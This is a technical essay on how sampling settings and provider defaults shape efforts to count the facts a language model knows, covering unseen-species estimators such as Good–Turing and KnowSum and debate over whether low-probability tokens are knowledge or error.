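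Four models are unlikely to produce the same long file by chance, so they probably shared a parent model or a training set. Ordinary web pages contain few arithmetic questions in the format Llama 3 produced, so its pretraining data probably included exam-style material. OLMo 1.7 offers some support for this reasoning, because its greedy text was a programming question and its developers had disclosed that they added instruction data late in training.

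However, the method fails on other models whose training is known. JetMoE's developers also described adding instruction data late in training, but its greedy text was the start of an ordinary C program. OpenHermes, a version of Mistral trained further on a large public set of instructions, code and mathematics, began an article about building a birdhouse. The Mistral base model listed ten things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Mistral has not published its training data, and the Tulsa list does not show whether the data included exam questions, because a model can be trained on such material and still write something else, as JetMoE did.

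Greedy decoding favors predictable formats, which explains both the successes and the failures. Suppose that 6% of a model's training documents begin with the word "Question", and the other 94% begin with thousands of different words, of which the most common is "The", at 5%. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will begin its greedy text with "Question", and a reader might wrongly conclude that it trained mainly on exam questions. Greedy decoding also favors software files, because they often open with the same few lines. Prose can begin in many ways, so its probability is spread thinly even when the training data contains a great deal of it.

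A greedy text from an empty prompt can therefore be a good hint that a certain format was in the training data, but it can't show how much of that format there was or that another format was absent. The text may not be the model's most probable one, since greedy decoding doesn't look ahead. Qwen's multiple-choice questions are better evidence because they turned up repeatedly across thousands of random samples. Kwon and Zou hypothesize that Qwen trained on a lot of exam material.

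### Settings the researcher did not choose

Researchers chose and reported the settings discussed so far, but others apply by default. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for the Transformers library, lists a default temperature of 1 and a default nucleus threshold of 1, which turns nucleus filtering off. But top-k defaults to 50 unless the model's configuration file sets another value. An earlier version of the page gave the same figure. The library decodes greedily unless the user turns sampling on.

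A researcher who turns sampling on and sets both temperature and the nucleus threshold to 1 may believe this is ancestral sampling, even though a default top-k filter is still running. The effect can be severe when the prompt is nearly empty. After an opening "The", GPT-2 had over ten thousand plausible next words by the standard of nucleus sampling, and the default would keep only fifty. Setting top-k to the vocabulary size disables the filter.

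Kwon and Zou report their temperature and nucleus threshold but no top-k value. If their software used each model's default top-k, the filter may have been stricter for some families than for others, and part of the difference between families would come from those defaults. Awad and colleagues, for example, list a recommended top-k of 20 for two other Qwen models. There is no sign that this happened, but a survey of this kind should report every setting, including those turned off.

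The one-step example with 53 topics shows how far apart common settings are. The table assumes that temperature comes before the filter.

| Setting | 60% topic | 25% topic | 10% topic | Rare topics still possible (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 60% | 25% | 10% | 50 |
| Top-k 50 | 60.2% | 25.1% | 10.0% | 47 |
| Nucleus 0.99 | 60.6% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 40 |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 63.2% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 0 |
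| T = 0.7, nucleus 0.9 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 0% | 0 |
| T = 0.3, no filter | 94.6% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 50, each about once in 1.9 billion texts |

Together AI, a company that hosts open models, suggests a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 for general chat. It also advises developers to keep a model provider's recommended settings wherever they exist. This advice is reasonable for anyone who wants good answers but bad for an inventory of topics. In the example, the 0.7 and 0.9 settings remove even a topic with a 10% share.

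The temperature of 0.3 comes from DeepSeek's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. When DeepSeek released V3-0324 in March 2025, it explained that many API users left the temperature at the default of 1.0. The company considered 0.3 more suitable, so its API converted a requested 1.0 into 0.3. A researcher who requested 1.0 to sample from the model's own distribution would have sampled from a very different one. In the composer example, the average wait for a given lesser-known composer would rise from 2,000 texts to about 276 million. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, and the conversion did not affect people who ran the model themselves.

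Some commercial models no longer let users choose the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page about the preceding version on Amazon's cloud service, lists the allowed values. Temperature must be 1.0 or omitted, top-p must be 0.99 or omitted, and top-k must be omitted. Users therefore cannot set top-p to 1 to make sure the filter is off, and the page does not give the value that applies when they omit it.

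For Claude models that accept these settings, AWS's *Request and Response* gives a default nucleus threshold of 0.999 with top-k off, which is close to ancestral sampling. This default would remove two of the sixty lesser-known composers, whereas 0.99 would remove twenty. The same page recommends top-k for removing "long tail low probability responses", which are what an inventory of rare items is meant to find.

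According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores all three sampling settings. A script that runs the same survey on ten models could therefore finish without an error message and produce a table headed "temperature 0.7", although one of the models never used that temperature.

OpenAI's API has had similar restrictions. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an error message in which the API rejects a temperature of 0.2 for GPT-5 mini and accepts only 1. An inventory needs a temperature of 1, but the message doesn't show whether the API also filters tokens. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error saying that reasoning models in the GPT-5 series do not return token probabilities. Without those probabilities, a researcher can't use forced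 scoring to check which tokens a hidden filter has removed.

The survey's design also can't be reproduced on some of these models. Anthropic no longer lets developers write the beginning of Claude Fable 5.2's reply, so they can't have the model continue from "Actually,". Developers also can't turn off its reasoning, although the model determines when and how much it reasons. When it reasons first, the visible text depends on reasoning that varies between samples, and a filter can remove a topic during the reasoning, before the answer begins.

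A researcher can crudely check a hosted model that answers immediately for a hidden top-k limit by sending it the same open-ended prompt 10,000 times and counting the different first tokens. Without a filter, the count should keep rising slowly as the sample grows. If it reaches exactly 50 and stays there, a limit of 50 is by far the most likely explanation. A hidden nucleus threshold is harder to recognise because the number of tokens it keeps changes with every prompt. A count that stops rising would still suggest one, but an unfiltered model with only a few plausible first tokens would give much the same result.

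## Counting distinct facts from samples

The number of different first tokens in a set of replies is a small inventory, and its expected growth follows from the tokens' probabilities. An item of probability q has a chance of 1 − (1 − q)^N of appearing in N independent draws, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of distinct items:

D(N) = Σ (1 − (1 − q)^N), summed over all items

In N samples, an item with probability q is almost certain to appear if q is far above 1/N, but it adds only about Nq to the expected number of distinct items if q is far below 1/N.

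### 100,000 items at one choice point

Suppose a model knows 100,000 items of some kind, such as diseases, and a single token determines which one it names. Each item's probability is proportional to 1/rank, so the second is half as likely as the first. The top item has a probability of 8.3%, the 827th about one in 10,000, and the last about one in 1.2 million.

| Decoder | Items kept | Found in 10,000 draws | Found in 1,000,000 draws |
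|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 100,000 | 4,320 | 80,700 |
| Typical 0.95 | 57,000 | 4,000 | 53,000 |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 29,850 | 3,600 | 29,600 |
| T = 0.7, no filter | 100,000 | 830 | 16,600 |
| Top-k 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The loss from nucleus sampling is hard to see in a small sample. Nucleus sampling excludes 70,150 items, but after 10,000 draws it has found only 17% fewer distinct items than ancestral sampling, which has reached fewer than 1,000 of the excluded items. After a million draws, nucleus sampling has found nearly all the items it can produce, and ancestral sampling has found almost three times as many.

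Lowering the temperature doesn't remove any items from the distribution, but at both sample sizes it yields far fewer distinct items than nucleus or typical sampling. It would take nearly three million draws at T = 0.7 to find as many items as nucleus sampling keeps.

Typical sampling admits the most likely item last here, and a threshold of 0.85 would exclude it.

The table describes one choice point with one probability distribution. If the 100,000 items were equally likely, 10,000 draws would yield about 9,500 distinct items with ancestral sampling, min-p or lowered temperature. In real text, the same name can also follow many different word sequences, so few items disappear as completely as they do here.

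Temperature matters much less when a question has one right answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 questions to four recent open models at T = 0 and T = 1, and the rate of complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. When several answers are right, sampling at a lower temperature misses some of them. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) used 100 database questions with two or three correct interpretations each and drew up to 200 answers per question. The samples drawn at the lowest temperature contained the smallest share of the correct interpretations.

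### Estimating what a sample missed

Nobody knows a real model's item probabilities in advance, so researchers have to estimate from the sample itself how much it misses. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It grew out of his wartime code breaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (Han, Niles-Weed et al., *Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

Let n₁ be the number of items that appear exactly once in N draws, n₂ the number that appear exactly twice, and so on. The estimator puts the total probability of all unseen items at n₁/N. This works because the two quantities have nearly the same expected value:

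expected probability of the unseen items = Σ q × (1 − q)^N

expected value of n₁/N = Σ q × (1 − q)^(N−1)

The terms differ by one factor of 1 − q, which is close to 1 for any rare item. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for every distribution. Under this bound, an estimate from 10,000 draws is within about 5 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. In the 100,000-item example, ancestral sampling would produce about 3,495 items exactly once, so the estimate is 35%, which matches the true figure.

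In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) prove the stronger result that the expected unseen probability depends almost entirely on the expected values of n₁, n₂ and the later counts, with a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. An estimator that uses all the counts has almost no bias, but it is too noisy to be practical.

The missing 35% of probability could belong to ten thousand items or to a billion. A simple estimate of the total divides the number of items seen by the share of probability they cover. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes this method before proposing a refinement. In the example, it gives 4,320 / 0.65, or about 6,600 items, when there are really 100,000. The estimate is too low because it treats unseen items as if they were about as likely as the seen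 ones, and here most of them are far rarer.

It is easier to predict how many new items the next draws will bring. The naturalist Alexander Corbet put this question to the statistician R. A. Fisher in the 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and wanted to know how many new ones another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the formula that Good and Toulmin later found for t times as many further draws:

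U(t) = t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

For Corbet's second trip, t is 1 and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − … is 75 new species. In the 100,000-item example, the same sum with expected counts is 3,495 − 410 + 138 − …, or about 3,180 new items in the next 10,000 draws. Computing D(20,000) − D(10,000) directly gives the same number.

The formula breaks down when t is much above 1, because the powers of t grow very quickly. Corbet caught six species exactly fifteen times. For a return trip three times as long as the first, each of those six would add 3^15, or more than 14 million, to the forecast.

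The smoothed version cuts the sum off at a random point and averages over the possible cut-offs, which multiplies each term by the probability that the sum includes it. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that this keeps predictions accurate for t up to some multiple of log N, and that no method can go further for every distribution. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that, for a fixed t, the best possible normalised squared error falls as N^(−2/(t+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. This is 1/√N at t = 3, but at t = 100 a sample a thousand times larger would reduce the error by only about 13%.

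Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the tail. The usual choice, discussed in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026), is a power law whose exponent can be estimated as n₁ divided by the number of distinct items seen. Applied to the example with t = 100, this predicts about 177,000 new items, although only 95,700 remain unseen. The prediction is too high because the example's tail stops at rank 100,000, which can't be inferred from the first 10,000 draws.

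Eriksson also distinguishes how much we will discover in a given number of further draws from how much we could discover at all. The Good–Toulmin formula and its smoothed form address only the first.

### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed estimator to language models and called the method KnowSum. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times for a list of 50 human diseases. The theorem prompt asked for variety and for less well-known theorems. They set the temperature to 1 and turned nucleus sampling off.

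The researchers then checked the names against databases. They counted a theorem if it had a match on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki and the matching name contained the word "theorem". Two names that led to the same page counted as one theorem. Diseases had to match an entry or synonym in the Human Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 diseases. The estimator used the frequencies of the verified names to predict how many new ones would appear in 100 times as many further queries (t = 100). The estimated total was this number plus the number of names already seen.

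| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
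| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs usually contained only part of their knowledge, and that accounting for the unseen part can change the models' ranking. Their main example is ChatGPT-3.5, which named more distinct theorems than ChatGPT-4o but has a lower estimated total. A larger share of ChatGPT-4o's theorems appeared at the lowest frequencies, so its estimated number of unseen theorems is high.

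Some of these totals are hard to believe as measures of knowledge, since a 3-billion-parameter Llama model is very unlikely to know six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More likely, some models give nearly the same list every time. ChatGPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 lists, while the Llama 70B model named it about 18,200 times. More varied lists produce higher totals, and post-training can reduce variety without removing any knowledge.

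The samples also differ in size. Claude's most frequent theorems all appear about 5,000 times, which suggests that it wrote roughly 5,000 lists, while other models wrote 30,000. Mistral's answers contained only about 17,000 valid names of mathematical results, compared with more than 500,000 for ChatGPT-4o. The check also accepted some entries that don't name a theorem, such as "List of Theorems" and the bare word "Theorem", which are both among Mistral's eight most frequent.

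### How much the estimated totals can bear

Li and colleagues tested the estimator by giving it a random half, third or quarter of the responses and having it predict how many new theorems the rest contained. The predictions were close to the actual counts. But these tests cover only t = 1, 2 and 3, and the published totals use t = 100. The natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of theorem names requested from each model, is about 13, so t = 100 is probably well outside the range that the theory supports.

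The formula itself shows what goes wrong. It uses only the counts up to some cut-off k, which was 8 for both ChatGPT models. At t = 100, the predicted number of unseen items works out as

7.7 n₁ − 26.4 n₂ + 52.4 n₃ − 65.2 n₄ + 52.0 n₅ − 25.9 n₆ + 7.4 n₇ − 0.9 n₈

If one theorem appeared four times instead of three, the estimated total would fall by about 118. The gap between the two ChatGPT models is 125, so the reversal in theorems could easily be chance. The reversal is somewhat better supported under a looser rule that also counts lemmas, laws, formulas and the like, which gives totals of 2,410 for ChatGPT-4o and 1,703 for ChatGPT-3.5.

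Some of the published totals contradict each other. For Mistral, Li and colleagues estimate 1,723 anatomical diseases (those that affect particular parts of the body) but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimate 241 theorems but only 203 theorems, lemmas, laws and so on combined, and Gemini's figures have the same problem. For Qwen, the estimator predicts 95 unseen anatomical diseases but no unseen diseases at all. The two figures in each pair can't both be right. The likely cause is the estimator's weights, which swing between +52 and −65.

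The researchers chose t = 100 because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. But the formula levels off with any data, so this doesn't show that the models were running out of new theorems. As t grows with k fixed at 8, the weights approach 8, −28, 56, −70 and so on, and the prediction approaches a constant. In the 100,000-item example, ancestral sampling would find about 76,700 new items in the next million draws, but the formula with k = 8 predicts 20,200.

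When nearly every item has appeared only once, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of k. In another task, Li and colleagues asked the models biomedical questions and counted the subject keywords attached to the questions they answered correctly. They counted 630 keywords for Mistral and estimated a total of 6,596. With k = 10, as here, the formula multiplies the number seen by 10.47 whenever every item has appeared exactly once, which for 630 keywords gives 6,596. With k = 8, the estimate would have been about 5,450, and with k = 6, about 4,280.

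The estimator still works well at short range. A researcher who has drawn 10,000 texts can use n₁, n₂ and the next few counts to judge whether another 10,000 are worth the cost. The totals at t = 100 are better read as rough signs that more facts would turn up.

### Why the estimate cannot restore deleted items

Li and colleagues also tried four decoder settings: temperatures of 0.7 and 1, each with and without nucleus sampling at 0.9. They plot the results without printing the numbers, and report that temperature 1 without nucleus sampling gave the highest counts for both theorems and diseases. The estimated totals were also highest at that setting. The model was the same each time, so an estimator that measured what the model knows should have given roughly the same total under all four settings. Instead, a stricter decoder lowered the estimate along with the count.

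The estimator predicts what further sampling would find. It assumes that the sampling done so far is representative of the sampling to come, as Li (2025) states in a talk also titled *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. Further draws must therefore come from the same decoder. An item that the decoder deletes everywhere has probability zero in both past and future draws, so it adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or any other count.

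Suppose one model knows only the 50 most likely items in the example and another knows all 100,000. Under top-k 50, once the filter has rescaled the probabilities, both produce the same distribution of samples, so no estimator can distinguish them, however large the sample. Corbet's forecast had the same limit, since it covered only the species that his trapping methods could catch.

Filters also make a sample look more complete than it is. Rescaling raises the probability of every surviving item, so fewer of them appear exactly once, which lowers the Good–Turing estimate of the probability missing from the sample. The next table compares that estimate after 10,000 draws with the total probability the model assigns, before filtering, to items not in the sample.

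| Decoder | Items seen once | Good–Turing estimate of unseen probability | Actual unseen share of the model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 3,495 | 35% | 35% |
| Typical 0.95 | 3,143 | 31% | 35% |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 2,696 | 27% | 34% |
| T = 0.7, no filter | 566 | 6% | 45% |
| Top-k 50 | 0 | 0% | 63% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 76% |

In the last two rows, every surviving item has appeared dozens of times or more, so KnowSum's formula would also predict no unseen items, and a researcher would report the 50 or 10 surviving items as the complete list. For nucleus sampling, the error is small at first and grows with the sample size. After a million draws, the Good–Turing estimate drops to 0.1%, while the true unseen share stays just above 10% because the deleted items hold 10% of the probability.

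Lowering the temperature leaves every item possible, so enough draws would eventually find them all, and the counts in principle carry some trace of them. But the estimate that unfound items hold 6% of the probability is correct only for the distribution at T = 0.7, and under the model's own distribution they hold 45%. Predicting the full 100,000 items would also require extrapolating much further than the estimator can, since a million draws at this temperature still find only 16,600.

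In an actual list of 20 theorems, each name changes the context for the next, so a filter may remove a theorem at the start of the list but keep it further down. Models also tend not to repeat themselves within a list, which pushes later entries towards rarer names. This is probably why asking for 20 theorems at a time found more than asking for ten. A list can therefore include some theorems that the filter would remove at a single choice point, but the estimate still covers only those that the decoder can produce in some list.

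### DeepSeek-V3's low counts

DeepSeek-V3 named only 148 different theorems in 30,000 lists. Li and colleagues also asked each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave 770 distinct answers, and DeepSeek-V3 gave seven. One possible reason is that DeepSeek's API converts a requested temperature of 1.0 to 0.3. In the 100,000-item example, 10,000 draws at T = 0.3 would find about 19 distinct items.

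This explanation is an inference that assumes Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API and a version of V3 to which the conversion applied. The timing fits, since DeepSeek described the conversion in March 2025 and the KnowSum paper appeared in June. The counts also fit. DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 lists. If a single choice decided whether the theorem appeared, odds of 29,999 to 1 at T = 0.3 would correspond to only about 22 to 1 at T = 1.

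The other models' results make the temperature explanation less convincing. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times, listed fewer distinct theorems than DeepSeek-V3 and gave only three distinct dream jobs, and there is no sign that Google converted its temperature. ChatGPT-4o also included the Pythagorean theorem almost every time. Post-training alone can evidently produce lists this uniform, so a converted temperature may explain DeepSeek's low counts only partly or not at all.

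Rerunning the test on V3's public weights at a true temperature of 1 would settle the question. The test could also have been run at that temperature through the API by requesting 1.7, because DeepSeek subtracts 0.7 from any requested temperature above 1.

### Changing the prompt

Repeating one prompt is an inefficient way to reach rare items, because most draws return names that the researcher already has. Researchers can instead change the context so that other items become likely. For example, theorems that a filter removes from a general list may rank near the top once the prompt names the mathematician who proved them. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) describes a method that asks a model for facts about one subject, picks out the people, places and things in the answer, and then asks about each of those. The GPTKB project used this method to collect 100 million statements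 about 6 million subjects, for more than $10,000 in API fees.

Size alone is a poor guide to how many of the statements are true, and researchers had checked only small samples of such collections. Giordano and Razniewski therefore built a test that measures both accuracy and coverage. They asked 20 models for everything they knew about each of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, and compared the answers with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most facts in the reference texts, 34.9%. GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate, with 82.7% of its statements supported, but it covered only 8.9% of the facts.

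The researchers conclude that the main weakness is how much the models leave out. But the coverage figures describe what a model writes in one answer to one prompt, and a second answer or a narrower question would bring out more. The recursive method can also miss subjects, because it asks only about those named in an earlier answer. If a filter removes a name wherever it might have come up, the method never asks about that subject.

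## Whether the discarded tail is knowledge or error

When a filter keeps a name out of every text, an inventory loses something only if the model had learned that name. People who recommend filters mostly regard the tail as a collection of mistakes. Their argument has three premises:

1. Models give too much total probability to tokens that do not fit the context.
2. One such token can derail the rest of the text.
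3. Cutting off the tail therefore removes more error than content.

### The evidence from GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues argued that the tail is a source of error when they introduced nucleus sampling in 2020. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoder. Ancestral samples, which are drawn from the full distribution, often drifted into nonsense. In one, a news story about stranded whales reported the migration of the "umidauda", an animal that does not exist. Holtzman and colleagues attributed such failures to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability.

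Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token. If a model's distribution matched human writing, its ancestral samples would have the same perplexity as human text. The Zipf coefficient describes how quickly word frequency falls with rank. The last column measures how hard it is to tell a decoder's texts from human ones using the model's probability for each text and people's ratings of how typical it seems. Higher scores are better. People rated 200 texts per decoder, with twenty ratings for each text.

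| Text | Perplexity | Zipf coefficient | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.93 | |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| T = 0.9, no filter | 10.25 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Top-k 40 | 6.88 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Top-k 640 | 13.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

These numbers are good evidence that unfiltered GPT-2 wrote badly, but weaker evidence about inventories. Ancestral sampling came closest to human word frequencies, although it used rare words slightly too often. Applied directly, the combined score gave top-k and nucleus sampling nearly zero, because a filter makes most tokens impossible. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the unfiltered distribution back in, so the 0.97 is the score of a decoder that could still produce any token.

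### Where the misplaced probability comes from

Hewitt and colleagues, who treat a model as the true distribution plus a thin layer of error, write this as a mixture:

p(v) = λ × p*(v) + (1 − λ) × q(v)

Here p* is the true distribution, q is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1, for example at least 0.8. The layer exists because the training penalty for each observed word, −log p(v), grows without limit as p(v) approaches zero. A model often sees each training text only once, so at every step it faces text on which it could be badly wrong, and it is safest to give every word a little probability.

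If the layer really is that even, it gives each word very little probability. With λ at 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a word that never occurs in the context gets a probability of about 0.000004. The lesser-known composers in the earlier example have 0.0005 each, 125 times as much. By this account they cannot be noise, yet nucleus sampling at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 both remove them.

Hewitt and colleagues penalize a filter for the true probability it deletes and for the probability it leaves on words that should never occur, with a separate weight for each. A company running a chatbot would put most of the weight on the second penalty. Someone compiling an inventory would put most of it on the first, and could reasonably prefer no filter.

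In Garcés Arias and colleagues' tests, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would have removed 8.8% of the tokens human writers used. This allows a rough check on the first premise. The filter removes at most 10% of the model's probability at any step, so after human-written text, the tail below the cutoff had at most 1.2 percentage points more probability than human usage justified. The tail's total probability was therefore about right for those models, but it may still have been on the wrong tokens. If writers use 500 sensible rare words and the model spreads the same total over 50,000 tokens, most tokens sampled from the tail will be errors.

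### The softmax bottleneck

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) examines one structural reason why real errors are not spread evenly. Every logit is an inner product with the same vector of a few thousand numbers, so a model cannot set tens of thousands of logits independently. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. A table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, has a rank of at most d + 1, where d is the length of the vector. The same table for real language probably has a much higher rank.

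In an extreme case, suppose the vector is a single number h, and three tokens have the vectors 1, 0 and −1, so their scores are h, 0 and −h. In some context, real text uses the first and third tokens half the time each and never uses the second. The model can make the first and third equally likely only by setting h to 0, which gives all three tokens a probability of one third. That value of h fits the data best, so even perfect training leaves a third of the probability on a token that never occurs in that context.

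No cutoff can help in this case, since the good and bad tokens have the same probability. Finlayson and colleagues found a milder version in GPT-2 XL, where some implausible tokens ranked above many plausible ones after the word "Taylor". They proposed a filter that uses the token vectors to identify tokens that must be possible. Suppose the model above never gives a token less than half its true probability. The second token might be impossible, because a true distribution of one half, zero and one half would have led training to the same output. But the first token must be possible, because if it never occurred, h = 0 would be the best fit only if the second token always occurred, and then the model's one third would be less than half the true probability. In pilot tests, this filter beat ordinary ones in automatic and human evaluations, but only at settings close to greedy decoding.

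### How high a safe threshold has to be

Finlayson and colleagues also prove that a high enough threshold admits no impossible tokens. Suppose the model gives every token at least a share r of its true probability. All tokens other than v then have a total of at least r × (1 − p*(v)), which leaves v with

p(v) ≤ 1 − r × (1 − p*(v))

If v never follows the context, p*(v) is zero, so the model gives v a probability of at most 1 − r. A filter that keeps only tokens with probability above 1 − r therefore removes every such token. The three-token model reaches this limit because it gives the possible tokens two thirds of their true probability and the impossible token the remaining third.

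This guarantee requires either a high threshold or a very accurate model. If a model never falls more than 10% short of a token's true probability, the safe threshold is 0.1, which would remove even the twelve famous composers, at about 0.08 each. For the guarantee to hold at 0.0009, the usual threshold for epsilon-sampling, the model could never fall short by more than 0.09%, and no one should expect such accuracy from a language model. The theorem gives a reason why cutting low-probability tokens removes errors, but the thresholds people use are far too low for it to apply. They presumably let some errors through while deleting valid tokens.

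### Does one bad token still derail a text?

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated derailment with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. The model's output was locally coherent, but when they mixed in a uniform distribution, the text turned to gibberish as soon as the model drew a word that its counts did not support. The last four words then formed a sequence that had never occurred in training, so the next word came from the uniform distribution alone.

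Neural models can generalise from similar contexts, so they do not necessarily fail this way. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models of up to 72 billion parameters at temperature one with no filter. They compared the average surprisal of human text under each model with that of the model's own samples. This is the GPT-2 study's perplexity comparison on a logarithmic scale, made separately at each position in the text. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens.

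The surprisal of human text stayed flat or fell slightly over a passage, while the surprisal of the samples kept rising. In prose, this drift was almost the same for larger models as for smaller ones. For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. At those rates, halving the gap would take a model about 200 times larger for prose and seven times larger for code. Today's base models may drift less than these 2024 families, but size alone would not have fixed the problem.

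Cao and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In their idealised model, text derails whenever the model writes a token that it saw exactly once in training. If word frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the share of such tokens in m training tokens shrinks as

m^(1/α − 1)

The measured α was about 1.1 for stories and 1.5 for code. At these values, a thousand times more training data would roughly halve the share for stories and cut it to a tenth for code.

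In this explanation, the tokens that derail a generated text are ones the model learned from real text, but its training included too few examples for it to continue well after them. If this is roughly right, a filter protects the rest of a text by discarding knowledge, and the second premise can be true while the third is false.

### Post-trained models at temperature one

Derailment at temperature one is much less common in post-trained models. Roush and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent on 50 real software problems, each of which can take hundreds of commands. At temperature one, it solved 46% with no filter and 46% with nucleus sampling at 0.9. If the agent writes 10,000 tokens in a run, it can average no more than one fatal token in about 13,000 to succeed 46% of the time. The calculation that assigns 3% of the probability at each step to ruinous tokens therefore does not apply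 to this model.

La Rosa found the same on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For the six models that kept their accuracy and ran with every filter, none of four filters clearly improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest of 96 differences was 3.3 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, having already lost 8 points on the harder test by temperature 1.0, and min-p and top-nσ each gained about 11 points. So it is worth testing each model before switching the filters off.

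According to Aboulalaâ, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs all default to temperature 1.0, while DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid both incoherence and endless repetition.

Cao and colleagues found that post-training lowered the entropy of a model's samples but raised the surprisal of human text, so the model covered less of what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Ancestral sampling from such a model is coherent partly because post-training has already suppressed much of the tail.

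Derailment also does less harm to an inventory than to a chatbot. The drift grows with length, so a researcher can sample short texts or discard those that derail. Six of La Rosa's models lost accuracy at temperature 1.3, and nearly all of the loss came from texts that ran to the length limit or gave no usable answer, which are easy to spot. For three of the six, the finished texts were about as accurate as those from greedy decoding. But if rare knowledge triggers derailment, discarding derailed texts will also remove some of that knowledge.

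### Valid and invalid tokens in the same tail

Testing the third premise requires examining what filters delete. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and distinguished two kinds of calibration that a distribution can lack. A distribution is order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid texts that begin with it. If a model is asked for a random digit, for example, all ten digits should be equally likely.

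To decide whether a token was valid, the researchers forced the model to use it, completed the text greedily, and had another language model score the result for grammar, sense and overall quality. They counted a token as valid if all three scores were high. The labels matched human judgments 81% of the time on 100 texts. Replacing the greedy completion with ten sampled ones barely changed the results.

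For one very short story that began with "In", they checked candidates far down the ranking for the second token:

| Rank | Token | How the story began | Score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | In 2045, the last library | 10 |
| 201 | Obsidian | In Obsidian City, the streetlamps | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 10,002 | Eco-Station | In Eco-Station 42, the last human | 10 |
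| 23,606 | gone | In gone, the clock struck thirteen | 7 |
| 35,007 | Darth | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

No cutoff can keep "Darth Vader" while excluding "eeded". Larger models were only slightly better at separating valid tokens from invalid ones. When the researchers required 80% of the kept tokens to be valid, the cutoff kept only a small share of the valid tokens at every model size they tested.

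They also measured how much variety was missing. One decoder drew its first two tokens only from those labelled valid and then continued normally. The average distance in meaning among its stories and other texts was 0.40. Among settings that kept at least 80% of texts valid, the highest averages were 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with either nucleus sampling or no filter. These differences are modest next to the spread of 0.11 to 0.15 in each figure, although the first decoder restricted only two tokens.

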